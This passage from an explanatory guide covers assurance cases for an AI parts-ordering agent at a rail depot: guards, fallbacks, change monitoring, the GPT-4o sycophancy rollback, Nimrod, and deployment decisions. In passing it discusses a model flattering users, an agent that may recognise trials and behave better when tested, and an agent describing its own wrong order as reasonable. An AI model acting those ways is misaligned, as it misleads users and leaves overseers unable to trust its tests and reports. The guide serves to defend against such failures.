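When a guard blocks an order or the agent stops, somebody still has to get the part. Winther and Fredriksen note that an organisation adding AI to an existing system already has a fallback it trusts. At the depot, that fallback is the buyers and their old procedure, provided the depot keeps enough buyers and they stay in practice.

Suppose the agent stops for a day. Reading 200 fault reports at two minutes each and placing 60 orders at ten minutes each takes

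200 × 2 + 60 × 10 = 1,000 minutes

or 16 hours and 40 minutes, so the depot needs three buyers on eight-hour shifts. A Simplex fallback doesn't have to do everything that the advanced system does. A simple program that reorders common parts when stock runs low might place half of the 60 orders. The remaining work would take 11 hours and 40 minutes, which two buyers could manage.

The fallback also needs a trigger. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) stress the need to detect when a system has left the conditions it was designed for and to switch to safe behaviour. For the depot, one trigger could be a fault report from a fleet that the agent has never handled. If only the guard has failed, the agent need not stop completely and could keep drafting orders for the buyers to check and place.

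The best evidence that the fallback works is a drill. The depot can switch the agent off on an ordinary working day, without warning the buyers, and count the late orders. The drill should also cover restarting the agent, because if buyers phoned in orders during the outage and nobody recorded them, the agent may order the same parts again.

### When no rule can recognise a bad order

These methods work best when engineers can define bad actions in advance, which they can't do for many agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended, so nobody can list them at design time. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) adds that these failures often come from lapses in reasoning, whereas traditional safety mechanisms deal with hardware faults and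 explicit logic errors. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this for general-purpose agents that do office work, where correctness is hard to specify or check and people may only "know it when [they] see it".

The depot has such cases, such as a report that a door is noisy in cold weather. The door might need grease, a new seal, a motor or nothing, and no short program can decide which. A stricter guard could also do harm. Winther and Fredriksen observe that a monitor limits how clever the AI can be, because it discards any output that breaks its rules, even if that output is better than the conventional answer.

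One reply is that a guard only has to recognise bad results, not the bad reasoning behind them. Countless lines of reasoning may lead an agent to order a brake part, but a single rule against ordering brake parts blocks the order in every case. Bloomfield and Rushby give logistics as an example of a specific purpose that lets engineers identify the hazards and work out how much assurance each part of the system needs.

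This reply is convincing for harms that are visible in the order itself, but not for a plausible order for the wrong part. Suppose rules can recognise only half of the harmful orders, and the guard catches 99% of those. It still misses 50.5% of all harmful orders, so the agent may propose no more than about 1 harmful order in 5,050 tasks, and the depot needs about 15,100 clean trials. Perfecting the guard on the half it covers would reduce that number by only about 150. The depot would gain far more by finding a way to check some of the other half.

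AI can check some of those orders. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running several instances of a model on slightly different inputs. The depot could reword each fault report and refer the report to a buyer if the agent then chose a different part. This would reveal unstable answers, but not a mistake the agent makes every time.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes several layers of protection with probabilistic guarantees, and lists four open problems that prevent a usable standard. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. Software can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but judging what a change means is still probabilistic and depends on careful calibration. An AI checker therefore needs the same evidence as any other guard, including harmful test orders and a count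 of false stops.

The depot can also take the hardest decisions away from the agent. If a tenth of the fault reports are too vague for a rule to check, buyers could decide those 20 a day themselves, which would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. The agent shouldn't choose which reports go to the buyers, because it may be confident about a report it has misunderstood. The mechanics' form could have a field for the part code, and software could send every report with that field empty to a buyer. The claim about the agent would then cover only the other 180 tasks.

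## Keep the argument valid when something changes

The depot's evidence describes the agent as it was when tested. Limits and guards make the case less dependent on the model, but they can stop working, for example if a programmer rewrites the purchasing software. Other organisations make many such changes without asking the depot. The case therefore needs rules for noticing changes and deciding which evidence is still valid.

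### Changes that can undo a case

| Change | How the depot might find out | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model version | A notice, or a new version name | Every trial of the agent's judgement |
| The host alters the service under the same name | Only by testing | The same trials, although the configuration record still looks correct |
| The builder edits the instructions or a tool | The builder's change log | Trials that used the old instructions or tool |
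| The agent adds to its memory | A log of additions | Trials that began with an empty memory |
| The depot gives the agent new work, such as a second fleet | The depot's own plans | The warrant that the trials resemble the real tasks |
| The supplier withdraws the service | A notice, or an outage | Any claim that needs the agent to be available |

Memory is especially hard to handle because nobody declares a change when the agent stores a note. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence valid but could defeat the agent's purpose. In Richard and colleagues' surveillance scenario, for example, the officer coming on watch needs the picture of the situation that the system built up during the previous watch.

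The depot's agent has less need to remember. The builder could clear its memory every night, except for a short list of notes that a buyer has approved, and start each trial with the same list.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version was sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

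The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

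Users therefore used three configurations in about five days: the update, the update with new instructions, and the old version again. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. An agent handling 200 tasks a day through such a service would have completed about 1,000 in that time, perhaps without its owner knowing anything had changed. At the depot, an overly agreeable model might accept a mechanic's mistaken guess about which part had failed.

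OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models in future. That would help, but a supplier can't warn customers about an effect it hasn't noticed, so the depot still needs its own tests.

### A supplier that became unavailable

The US military lost access to Anthropic's model, Claude, because the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, which was already widely embedded in its systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting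 in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The military signed a new supplier much faster than it moved its work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. About six months later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael said that Maven, a system for analysing intelligence data, had switched months earlier. A BBC report from October, in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), presents Maven's switch as more recent.

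Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that an executive at Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the replacement had no operational impact. Michael and the executive both have an interest in presenting the move as a success, and neither statement includes an error rate. Users' preference is also weak evidence of dependability, since users seemed to like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

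A deployer that wants a spare model should therefore test the spare before it is needed. An untested spare could get the depot's agent running again, but the deployer would lack the evidence that the agent was still dependable. The buyers would have to check the agent's work or do it themselves until the trials were finished.

### Rules to write in advance

The depot should write four rules before the agent starts work, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running:

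1. **Tie each piece of evidence to a configuration.** Each result should name the entry in the depot's dated configuration record that was in force during the test.
2. **Give the evidence an expiry date.** After that date it no longer counts, even if nobody knows of a change.
3. **Name the events that void it sooner.** Some changes void all the evidence, some require a partial re-test and some have no effect.
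4. **State which powers the agent loses** until somebody has revalidated the evidence.

The expiry date protects against changes that nobody notices. Suppose changes of this kind occur at random, once every 120 days on average. The chance of at least one within 30 days is

1 − e^(−30/120) ≈ 22%

and within 90 days it is about 53%. Evidence from before the depot's mission would therefore more likely than not be out of date by the end.

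The Agent Reliability Profiles in Hsu and colleagues' examples last at most one month, compared with three months for RobotCorp's claim. As an alternative, Hsu and colleagues suggest that a profile could lapse automatically after a set number of days unless somebody renews it each time. If the depot adopted this rule and a manager forgot the renewal, the agent would lose its powers rather than carry on without valid evidence.

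Their list of voiding events includes a new field of work, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and any change to the model or its software that "can alter tested behavior". People could disagree about whether a change meets the last criterion, because a builder may sincerely believe that rewording an instruction is harmless. The depot could treat every such edit as a voiding event unless a named person records why it isn't. If many agents share a platform, a material change to the platform voids all their profiles at once.

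For the fourth rule, *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) proposes that an agent's authority shrink automatically when its evidence lapses. A coding agent might still prepare a change but lose permission to merge it. The paper describes a research agenda, not a working system, but the depot could build a simple version. Every morning, the purchasing software would compare the agent's running configuration with the approved record. If they differed, or the evidence had expired, the agent could draft orders but not place them.

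### Scheduled checks for agents that staff build

Many agents have no engineer to run such a procedure. In July 2026, Levy and Berger proposed scheduled checks for agents that non-engineers build. Each agent gets a "readiness contract", a list of minimum conditions for use, which software checks periodically and after relevant changes. Their example, an agent that extracts information from technical documents, has five conditions:

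- The source documents and their index are reachable.
- Sample queries return current and relevant material.
- The tools work and return the expected fields.
- The output has the required structure.
- The agent has a valid owner and a route for reporting problems.

If a less important agent fails a check, only its owner may need to know. If the agent does regular operational work, an administrator should also know and may restrict its use until it passes. More frequent checks find problems sooner, but they cost more and raise more alarms.

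The checks show that an agent is ready to work, but they don't show that its answers are right. The depot's agent could meet all five conditions and still order the wrong door motor. If an AI model performs the checks, changing that model can also make them less reliable.

### What each way of managing change costs

| Approach | What it protects against | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Unexpected changes to the model | Missed repairs and improvements, and a large re-test when the supplier retires the version |
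| Staged release | A bad version reaching every task at once | Running two versions, and waiting longer for results |
| Continuous monitoring | Changes that nobody announced, including changes to memory and data | Staff time for alarms, and some harm before anyone notices |

A dependability argument is easiest to make for a fixed model version, but a customer of a hosted model can use that version only while the host offers it. Even if the model stays fixed, the stock records, the agent's memory and the kinds of fault that trains develop can change.

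Staged release limits harm by reducing the number of tasks a new version handles between its first harmful action and the response. Suppose the depot handles 200 tasks a day, and a new version places a harmful order in 1 of every 200 tasks. On average, the first harmful order comes after 200 tasks, whatever share of the work the new version gets. That takes one day at full use and ten days at a tenth. If the depot then needs two days to notice the order and react, it should expect two more harmful orders in that time at full use, but only 0.2 at a tenth.

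Monitoring finds changes only after they have happened, so it complements the other two approaches. The depot could keep fixed whatever it controls, stage the changes it knows about and monitor for the rest.

### Connect measurements to claims

In a dynamic safety case, engineers link measurements from the working system to the claims they bear on, so they can check whether the case still holds and update it as results arrive. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, does this with safety performance indicators, each of which has a threshold and is tied to a specific claim. If a self-driving car repeatedly passes closer to cyclists than its safety case claims, the indicator shows that the claim is false, even if the car has never hit anyone.

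The depot could use indicators like these:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 stock record in 50 shows stock that isn't there | Errors in a month's 600 shelf counts | 20 (12 would match the claim) | Staff look at the shelf before the agent relies on a record |
| The agent makes no more mistakes than in its trials | Wrong orders that buyers find in a week | 7 | The agent only drafts orders |
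| The trials resembled the real work | Share of reports about faults that the trials did not include | 5% in a week | Buyers handle those faults |
| Buyers take over in time | Referrals that have waited more than two hours | 1 | A manager assigns another buyer |

The third indicator can give a warning before the agent makes any mistake. Counting harmful orders alone would be too slow, since the depot's limit allows only about one every 50 days.

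Britto wants an automatic way to identify which claims, assumptions and tests each change affects, and which evidence engineers can reuse. For a small case, a spreadsheet that lists the configuration behind each piece of evidence would do much of this. Somebody still has to judge whether a change matters.

### Detect a real change

An unchanged agent can answer the same question differently on different days. Richard and colleagues therefore begin by measuring ordinary variation. Testers run the agent repeatedly on the same tasks, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and record its results and steps. A later difference matters only if it is larger than this variation.

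Suppose the agent made a wrong order of any severity in 1 of every 500 trial tasks. In a week of 1,400 tasks, the depot should expect 2.8 such errors. If it raises an alarm at seven, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of weeks while the error rate stays the same. If the rate increases fivefold, the alarm will almost certainly sound in the first week. But if the rate doubles, the alarm has about a 33% chance of sounding each week, so the depot will take about three weeks on average to notice.

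The depot can detect a change of model sooner by giving the agent the same 100 past fault reports every night, without letting it place orders. Suppose an average of two answers differ from the recorded ones by chance, and a new model raises that average to eight. An alarm set to sound at seven differing answers has about a 70% chance of catching the new model on the first night, and gives a false alarm about once in 250 nights. When it sounds, a buyer has to check whether the changed answers are worse, since some may be improvements.

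Richard and colleagues warn that monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline. If the error rate rises by 5% a week, each week looks much like the one before, but after 13 weeks the rate has nearly doubled. The depot should also compare current results with a fixed reference, such as its original trials.

### Diagnose the cause

Logs can show which notes and tools the agent used when its behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. Richard and colleagues describe two further methods. Testers can replay a recorded run with the original tool replies, or alter the memory while keeping everything else the same. The depot could combine the two by running the same past reports in three ways:

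| Agent's memory | Tool replies | Compare with | A difference suggests a change in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting notes only | Recorded | The original answers | The model, the host or the instructions |
| Starting notes only | Live | The first run | The tools or data |
| Current notes | Recorded | The first run | The memory |

Testers need to repeat each run several times because results ordinarily vary. If the agent now makes a search it didn't make before, the testers will have no recorded reply for it and can't complete that run in the same way.

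Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and comparing it with the working one. This works less well with a rented model. If the frozen and working copies of the depot's agent both call the host's current model, a new model will affect both. Comparing them can reveal a change in memory but not the change of model, so the depot also needs the recorded answers.

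Extra orders for heaters in November may be a correct response to the weather, so the depot should check the information behind a change in the agent's behaviour before correcting anything.

### Correct it everywhere

Suppose the agent wrongly noted on day 12 that a seal was discontinued, and later wrote a summary recommending a different seal and ordered ten of them. Deleting the note would leave the summary and the order in place.

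Richard and colleagues divide the correction into three tasks: deciding which entries are still valid, correcting everything that depends on the bad entry, and establishing a new tested baseline without discarding all the agent's memory. Restoring the memory from day 11 would remove the mistake, but also every useful note since then. A more selective repair requires each note to include its source from the moment the agent writes it, and they say few systems record sources.

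The depot could agree some corrections in advance. US medical device regulators accept plans that pre-authorise a limited range of changes. A similar plan might let a buyer delete a false note but require a trial before anyone edits the agent's instructions. Richard and colleagues say it is still an open question how much change in behaviour should trigger revalidation, a return to an earlier version or retirement. The depot's threshold of seven wrong orders a week is therefore a judgement it has to defend.

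### The host replaces the model on day 40

Suppose the host replaces the ordering agent's model on the evening of day 40 and announces the change that day. The agent has completed 8,000 of its 18,000 tasks. The new version doesn't match the approved record, so the purchasing software withdraws the agent's permission to place orders before work starts on day 41. The depot then goes through its evidence:

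| Evidence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the spending cap and the ban on brake parts | Survives | The purchasing software enforces both |
| Shelf counts and the supplier's delivery record | Survives | Neither depends on the model |
| The supplier's guarantee of an answer within a minute | Needs a check | The new model may send more than the permitted 60 requests a minute |
| The guard's measured miss rate | Needs a re-test | The new model may make different mistakes |
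| Buyers' success with planted errors | Needs a re-test | The new model may explain wrong orders more persuasively |
| Trial results and the 40-day error record | Lapses | They describe the old model |
| Trial tasks and the answers that buyers checked | Reusable | The correct part for an old fault report is still the same |

From day 41 the agent drafts orders, and a buyer compares each of the 200 daily tasks with the mechanic's original report. This takes one buyer most of a shift, whereas the depot would need three buyers if the agent stopped completely.

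Meanwhile, the depot repeats its trials. To have 95% confidence in the two results together, it needs 3,688 trial tasks without a harmful proposal, and the guard, which is allowed to miss up to 10% of harmful orders, has to catch all 36 harmful test orders. With 20 copies running at two minutes a task, the trials take about six hours. If the new model's answers differ from the checked ones in 5% of tasks, a buyer has to examine about 184 answers, which takes another six hours. Checking all 3,688 would take 123 hours.

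A good model can still fail this trial. If it proposes a harmful order in only 1 task in 10,000, it has a 31% chance of doing so at least once in 3,688 tasks. The depot should decide in advance whether a failure leads to a longer trial, a return to the old version if the host still offers it, or a switch to a spare model. If the builder edits the instructions after a failure, the next trial should use tasks the depot has held back. Otherwise the builder could keep adjusting the agent until it passed one particular set of tasks.

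If the trial succeeds, the agent can place orders for a random tenth of the fault reports while a buyer approves the orders for the rest. The depot can increase the agent's share each week if no indicator crosses its threshold. Any harmful orders from the first 40 days still count toward the mission's limits on harm after the switch to the new model.

The outcome could be worse if the host did not announce the change and kept the old version name. The morning comparison of configurations would show no difference, and the nightly test would have about a 70% chance of raising an alarm before work began on day 41. If every check missed the change, the agent could complete at most 4,000 tasks on the untested model before it lost its permission to place orders, because the evidence was last renewed on day 30 and is valid for 30 days.

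## Review the case and decide whether to deploy

The rules for handling changes complete the depot's case, but nobody has yet tried to find flaws in it. Someone who did not write the case should do this before the agent starts work, just as the rail industry requires an assessor from outside the project team. A manager then has to decide what to do about the remaining doubts.

### How to attack the argument

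In eliminative argumentation, people gain confidence in a claim by looking for reasons to doubt it and eliminating them one at a time. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) describes this as an iterative process. Even many supporting documents add little confidence if nobody has asked what would make the claim false.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 has the reviewer check that each step follows, search for defeaters, and then weigh the doubts that nobody could remove. Barrett and colleagues add prompts for finding contradictions. At the depot, the work could go like this:

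1. Take each warrant in turn, assume that the evidence is accurate, and look for a way the claim could still be false.
2. Compare the parts of the case with each other. One part may assume that three buyers can take over if the agent stops, while another keeps one of them busy all day approving orders.
3. Check that each term keeps its meaning. If "wrong order" means any mistake in the trial log but only a costly one in the summary, the two error rates aren't comparable.
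4. Record every doubt as resolved, accepted or open, including the ones that turned out to be mistaken, so that the next reviewer can see why.

Gohar and colleagues propose a "defeater card" for this record, based on 46 papers about documenting such doubts. The card covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how to deal with it. They found that several published defeaters were little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate.

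One of their own cards records a challenge to a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft. The safety case relies on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share. Engineers could stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but that remedy isn't available on every drone, so the card stays open.

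A stack of cards can also mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A reviewer should therefore look for missing doubts rather than rely on the number resolved. Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how well people use the cards in practice.

### Three doubts about the ordering agent

Suppose the depot's reviewer raises three defeaters.

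The case cites a test of the pack-size check on version 1.3 of the agent, but the depot will use version 1.4, which may lack the check. The builder repeats the trial orders on version 1.4 for parts sold singly, in tens and in fifties, and every quantity is right. The reviewer marks this defeater as resolved for version 1.4 only.

**The remaining errors in stock records are an accepted risk.** Staff check the shelf when a record shows only one or two parts left, but the depot still expects about 1.1 harmful omissions from other wrong records. Checking the remaining 45 searches a day, at five minutes each, would take about 338 hours over the mission and cost £10,125 at £30 an hour. If a harmful omission costs £2,000 on average, those checks would save at most £2,200. The manager accepts the risk in writing after the reviewer confirms that total omissions from all causes stay within the limit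 of 3.6.

**Open: the agent may have recognised the trials.** If it took special care because it was being tested, it may make more mistakes at work. The reviewer fills in a card:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does it challenge? | The warrant that the agent will work as well as it did in the trials |
| Why does it matter? | Nearly all the evidence about the agent's judgement comes from those trials |
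| Who raised it? | A software tester from another depot |
| When does it apply? | From the first working day, and again after every change of model |
| Where does it apply? | The choice of part, quantity and date, but not the spending cap or the ban on brake parts |
| How could the depot deal with it? | Compare mistakes in real work with those in the trials |
| Status | Open, because the developer did not answer a request for its own results on test recognition |

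Rereading the trial logs would not settle whether the model recognised the trial as a test, because a model can do so without writing it down. The depot has to choose a form of approval that accounts for that doubt.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

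BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The review's executive summary, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left this way.

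Neither of the other two organisations caught the problem. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004 a duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But 30 years without a fire of this kind would show, at 95% confidence, only that the fleet averages fewer than one such fire every ten years. Part of the record also came from different conditions, before engineers added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989 and the air force began flying the aircraft more intensively in the late 1990s.

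### Signs that the writers had already decided

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists twelve faults he found in military safety cases. He also recommends an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, on seven traps for their writers. Several of these suggest checks that the depot's reviewer could make:

| Warning sign | What the reviewer could check |
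|---|---|
| The writers begin by assuming that the system is safe | Ask which result would have made them recommend refusal, and whether they chose it before the trials |
| A summary says that all hazards are under control and refers readers to a log | Count the open entries in the log |
| Minor hazards get as much space as catastrophic ones | Ask the writers to name the three worst hazards without looking them up |
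| Outside consultants wrote the case, and operators had no part in it | Ask a buyer on shift what the case assumes about their work |
| The writers explain away a defect that they could have fixed | Ask what a redesign would cost |
| A huge diagram impresses readers | Ask someone to explain one branch in plain words |

Barrett and colleagues add that a case may be coherent only because its writers narrowed the system boundary or played down an expert's dissent. The depot could make its case look better by declaring the buyers out of scope. The case would then not cover buyers who approve orders without reading them.

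### Whether safety cases improve decisions

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to direct attention to managing risk. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers. The ministry later considered and rejected risk cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

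Direct evidence of the effect of safety cases is scarce, as studies cited by Sujan and colleagues (2016) also suggest. Wilkinson replies to Nancy Leveson's criticism that the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster chose safety cases for offshore platforms because prescriptive rules alone would not have been enough. That shows what a careful inquiry expected, but not whether safety cases had the intended effect. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) observe that supporters have relied on theory and on "plausible, common-sense arguments". Two of the three also wrote the BIG argument, so the criticism comes from within the field.

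Whether safety cases prevent disasters is hard to study because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, adopts safety cases, and then has only one in the next 30 years. Even if safety cases had no effect, it would have about a 20% chance of doing that well. Regulations, equipment and management usually change over such a period too.

Researchers can study reviewers more easily than disasters. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed ratings from an earlier study by Viger and colleagues, in which two safety experts judged 171 AI-generated defeaters for cases about a car's cruise control and a particle accelerator at CERN. The experts scored how well each defeater described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

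κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The highest kappa for any part of the ratings was 0.442. On the reasons in the cruise-control defeaters, the experts agreed 56% of the time, and chance would give about 57%, so kappa was slightly negative. Two people rating one set of defeaters can't represent all reviewers, but a deployer shouldn't assume that a second expert would reach the same verdict as the first.

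Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for frontier AI because he thinks writing them harms researchers' thinking. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. His concern is easy to understand after Nimrod, because people assigned to argue that a system is safe have a reason to stop looking for problems once they have a good argument.

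Others who work on these cases are divided. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a survey of expert opinion, Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Writing about them led him to consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. But he prefers risk reports in the near term, partly because companies writing them report the risks they observe and don't have to persuade anyone that a system is safe.

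The York paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case already consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. It argues that Greenblatt has described "paper safety", which safety engineers also condemn, and that the remedy is to use more of the established method. This answers the claim that developers must choose between arguments and evidence, but it doesn't resolve the concern about bias, because the Nimrod case was written under a regime that already required hazard analysis and had an independent adviser.

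For the depot, the safer course is to collect evidence that could count against the agent, set the conditions for refusing deployment before the trials, and show the reviewer the raw results before the argument. An organisation with many agents could test the objection by planting flaws in some sets of evidence, giving half its reviewers the finished case and the other half only the evidence, and comparing how many flaws each group finds.

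### The trouble with a single confidence score

A manager who receives a long argument may ask for one number that says how far to trust it. Suppose the depot's claim depends on five warrants, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

But the figure could be as high as 95% if one hidden fault would defeat all five warrants at once, and it would be 75% if no two would ever fail together. The reviewer rarely has evidence about which of these figures is closest. If the writer splits each warrant into two steps and the reviewer gives every step 95%, the calculation that assumes independence falls to about 60%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

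The number also leaves out any defeater that nobody thought of. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour. Some researchers nevertheless want safety cases to make probabilistic claims, because an unqualified statement that a system is safe does not show how sure its writers are. One expert in the 2025–26 debate, quoted anonymously in the survey, agrees that claims need a level of confidence but says that level is hard to determine.

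The depot can use numbers for things it has counted, such as wrong orders in trials, and report doubts about the argument in words. It should never let a high overall score override an open defeater that could make the claim false.

### When AI helps to write the case

Writers increasingly use AI to draft assurance cases and look for defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Odu and colleagues that found AI-written cases "relatively good" but not good enough to certify mission-critical systems without human intervention. They also cite Graydon (2025), who notes that some researchers now use "defeater" to mean a hazard or a failure, though it originally meant a flaw in reasoning. A general search for defeaters may therefore not replace a hazard analysis. Models have improved quickly, so newer ones may do better on the same tasks.

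Rohlinger and colleagues also trained software to rate AI-generated defeaters. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match with the human ratings. This could help a reviewer sort hundreds of suggestions. But they trained it on ratings that the two experts agreed on, so it may repeat any mistakes the experts shared. The score measures only how well it imitates those experts, so the defeaters it rates highly may not be the ones that matter most.

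A more serious problem arises if the system under review helps to write its own case. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that security practice has assumed that people do the analysis and the system takes no part in it. An agent may now produce the tests, summarise the evidence and explain its own actions. Its explanations can be just as fluent when they are unfounded, and anyone who can influence its inputs may be able to influence what it writes.

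Suppose the depot's agent summarises its own trial logs and describes a wrong order as "a reasonable substitution". The builder's drafting tool, which runs on the same model, copies the phrase into the case. If a reviewer then asks a third copy of the model to check the case, the reviewer may get three accounts that agree because they all repeat the same mistake.

The depot can take some precautions:

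- Software that the agent cannot alter records the trials, and the reviewer works from those records.
- The case states which parts an AI drafted and which model it used.
- A person checks a random sample of references against the original evidence. If 10 of 200 references don't support their claims, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
- A named person takes responsibility for each conclusion. As Dykstra observes, an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be.

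### Ask the manager to show that they understand

Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. AI drafting and pressure for fast releases weaken that evidence. They therefore propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case whose claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D" on the basis of the available evidence and analysis.

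The manager has to understand the argument for safety, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. A manager might understand every detail of a proposal for full approval and never have asked whether a short trial would be better. For each subject, the manager demonstrates five abilities. The depot could test them like this:

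| Ability | Task for the manager |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace the limit on harmful orders back to the trials and the guard's miss rate |
| Explain | Tell a buyer, without AI help, why the agent may not order brake parts |
| Predict | Say which evidence lapses if the host replaces the model tonight |
| Challenge | Find the flaw in a plausible but faulty AI-written summary |
| Revise | Say what must change before the agent can serve a second fleet |

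Nobody can understand every part of a large case, so the manager may rely on someone else's understanding but has to say whose and why. The statement also lists what the manager does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The depot's manager may not need to know how the guard's code works if its test results are enough. But if the manager does not know whether the guard and the agent read the same parts list, that would be a reason to wait.

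Barrett and colleagues also treat a manager's unease as a reason to look for a defeater. Nobody has taken their tests yet, so it is unclear whether people who pass make better decisions. The tests would at least expose managers who had not read the case, like QinetiQ's representatives on Nimrod.

### Choose the form of approval

The reviewer reports the doubts, but the person accountable for the agent's use decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. At the depot, a manager can make this decision for financial losses but must refer any risk to life to the railway's head of safety. Whoever decides must be free to refuse deployment. The Ministry of Defence's guidance on safety cases has a section on what to do if the case concludes that the system is not safe enough.

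When some evidence is unobtainable, the choice depends mainly on how bad the harm could be, whether limited use would supply the evidence, and how long the existing evidence will stay valid:

| Decision | When it is suitable | What it could mean at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An open defeater could lead to intolerable harm, and no tested control outside the model prevents it | The agent may not order brake parts |
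| Restricted trial | Limited use could settle the open defeater, and other controls keep any harm tolerable | The agent proposes orders and a buyer approves each one |
| Time-limited approval | No open defeater could make the claim false, but the evidence may soon go out of date | The agent places orders for 30 days, after which its permission lapses unless the manager renews it |
| Full approval | The same is true, and the deployer controls or can reliably detect every change that would void the evidence | The agent works for the whole mission unless such a change occurs |

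The manager can make different decisions about different powers. Here the manager can't immediately approve the agent for ordinary parts, because it may recognise when it is being tested. A restricted trial can test whether it makes more mistakes at work than in the tests. A trial of 5,000 real tasks takes 25 days, and having a buyer spend two minutes on each task costs about £5,000.

At the error rate in its earlier trials, the agent should make about 10 wrong orders in 5,000 real tasks. The manager decides in advance that the agent fails if buyers find 16 or more wrong orders. If its true error rate hasn't changed, it has about a 5% chance of failing. If the rate is two and a half times as high in real use, it has about a 98% chance of failing. These figures assume that buyers check the orders as carefully as they checked the trial results.

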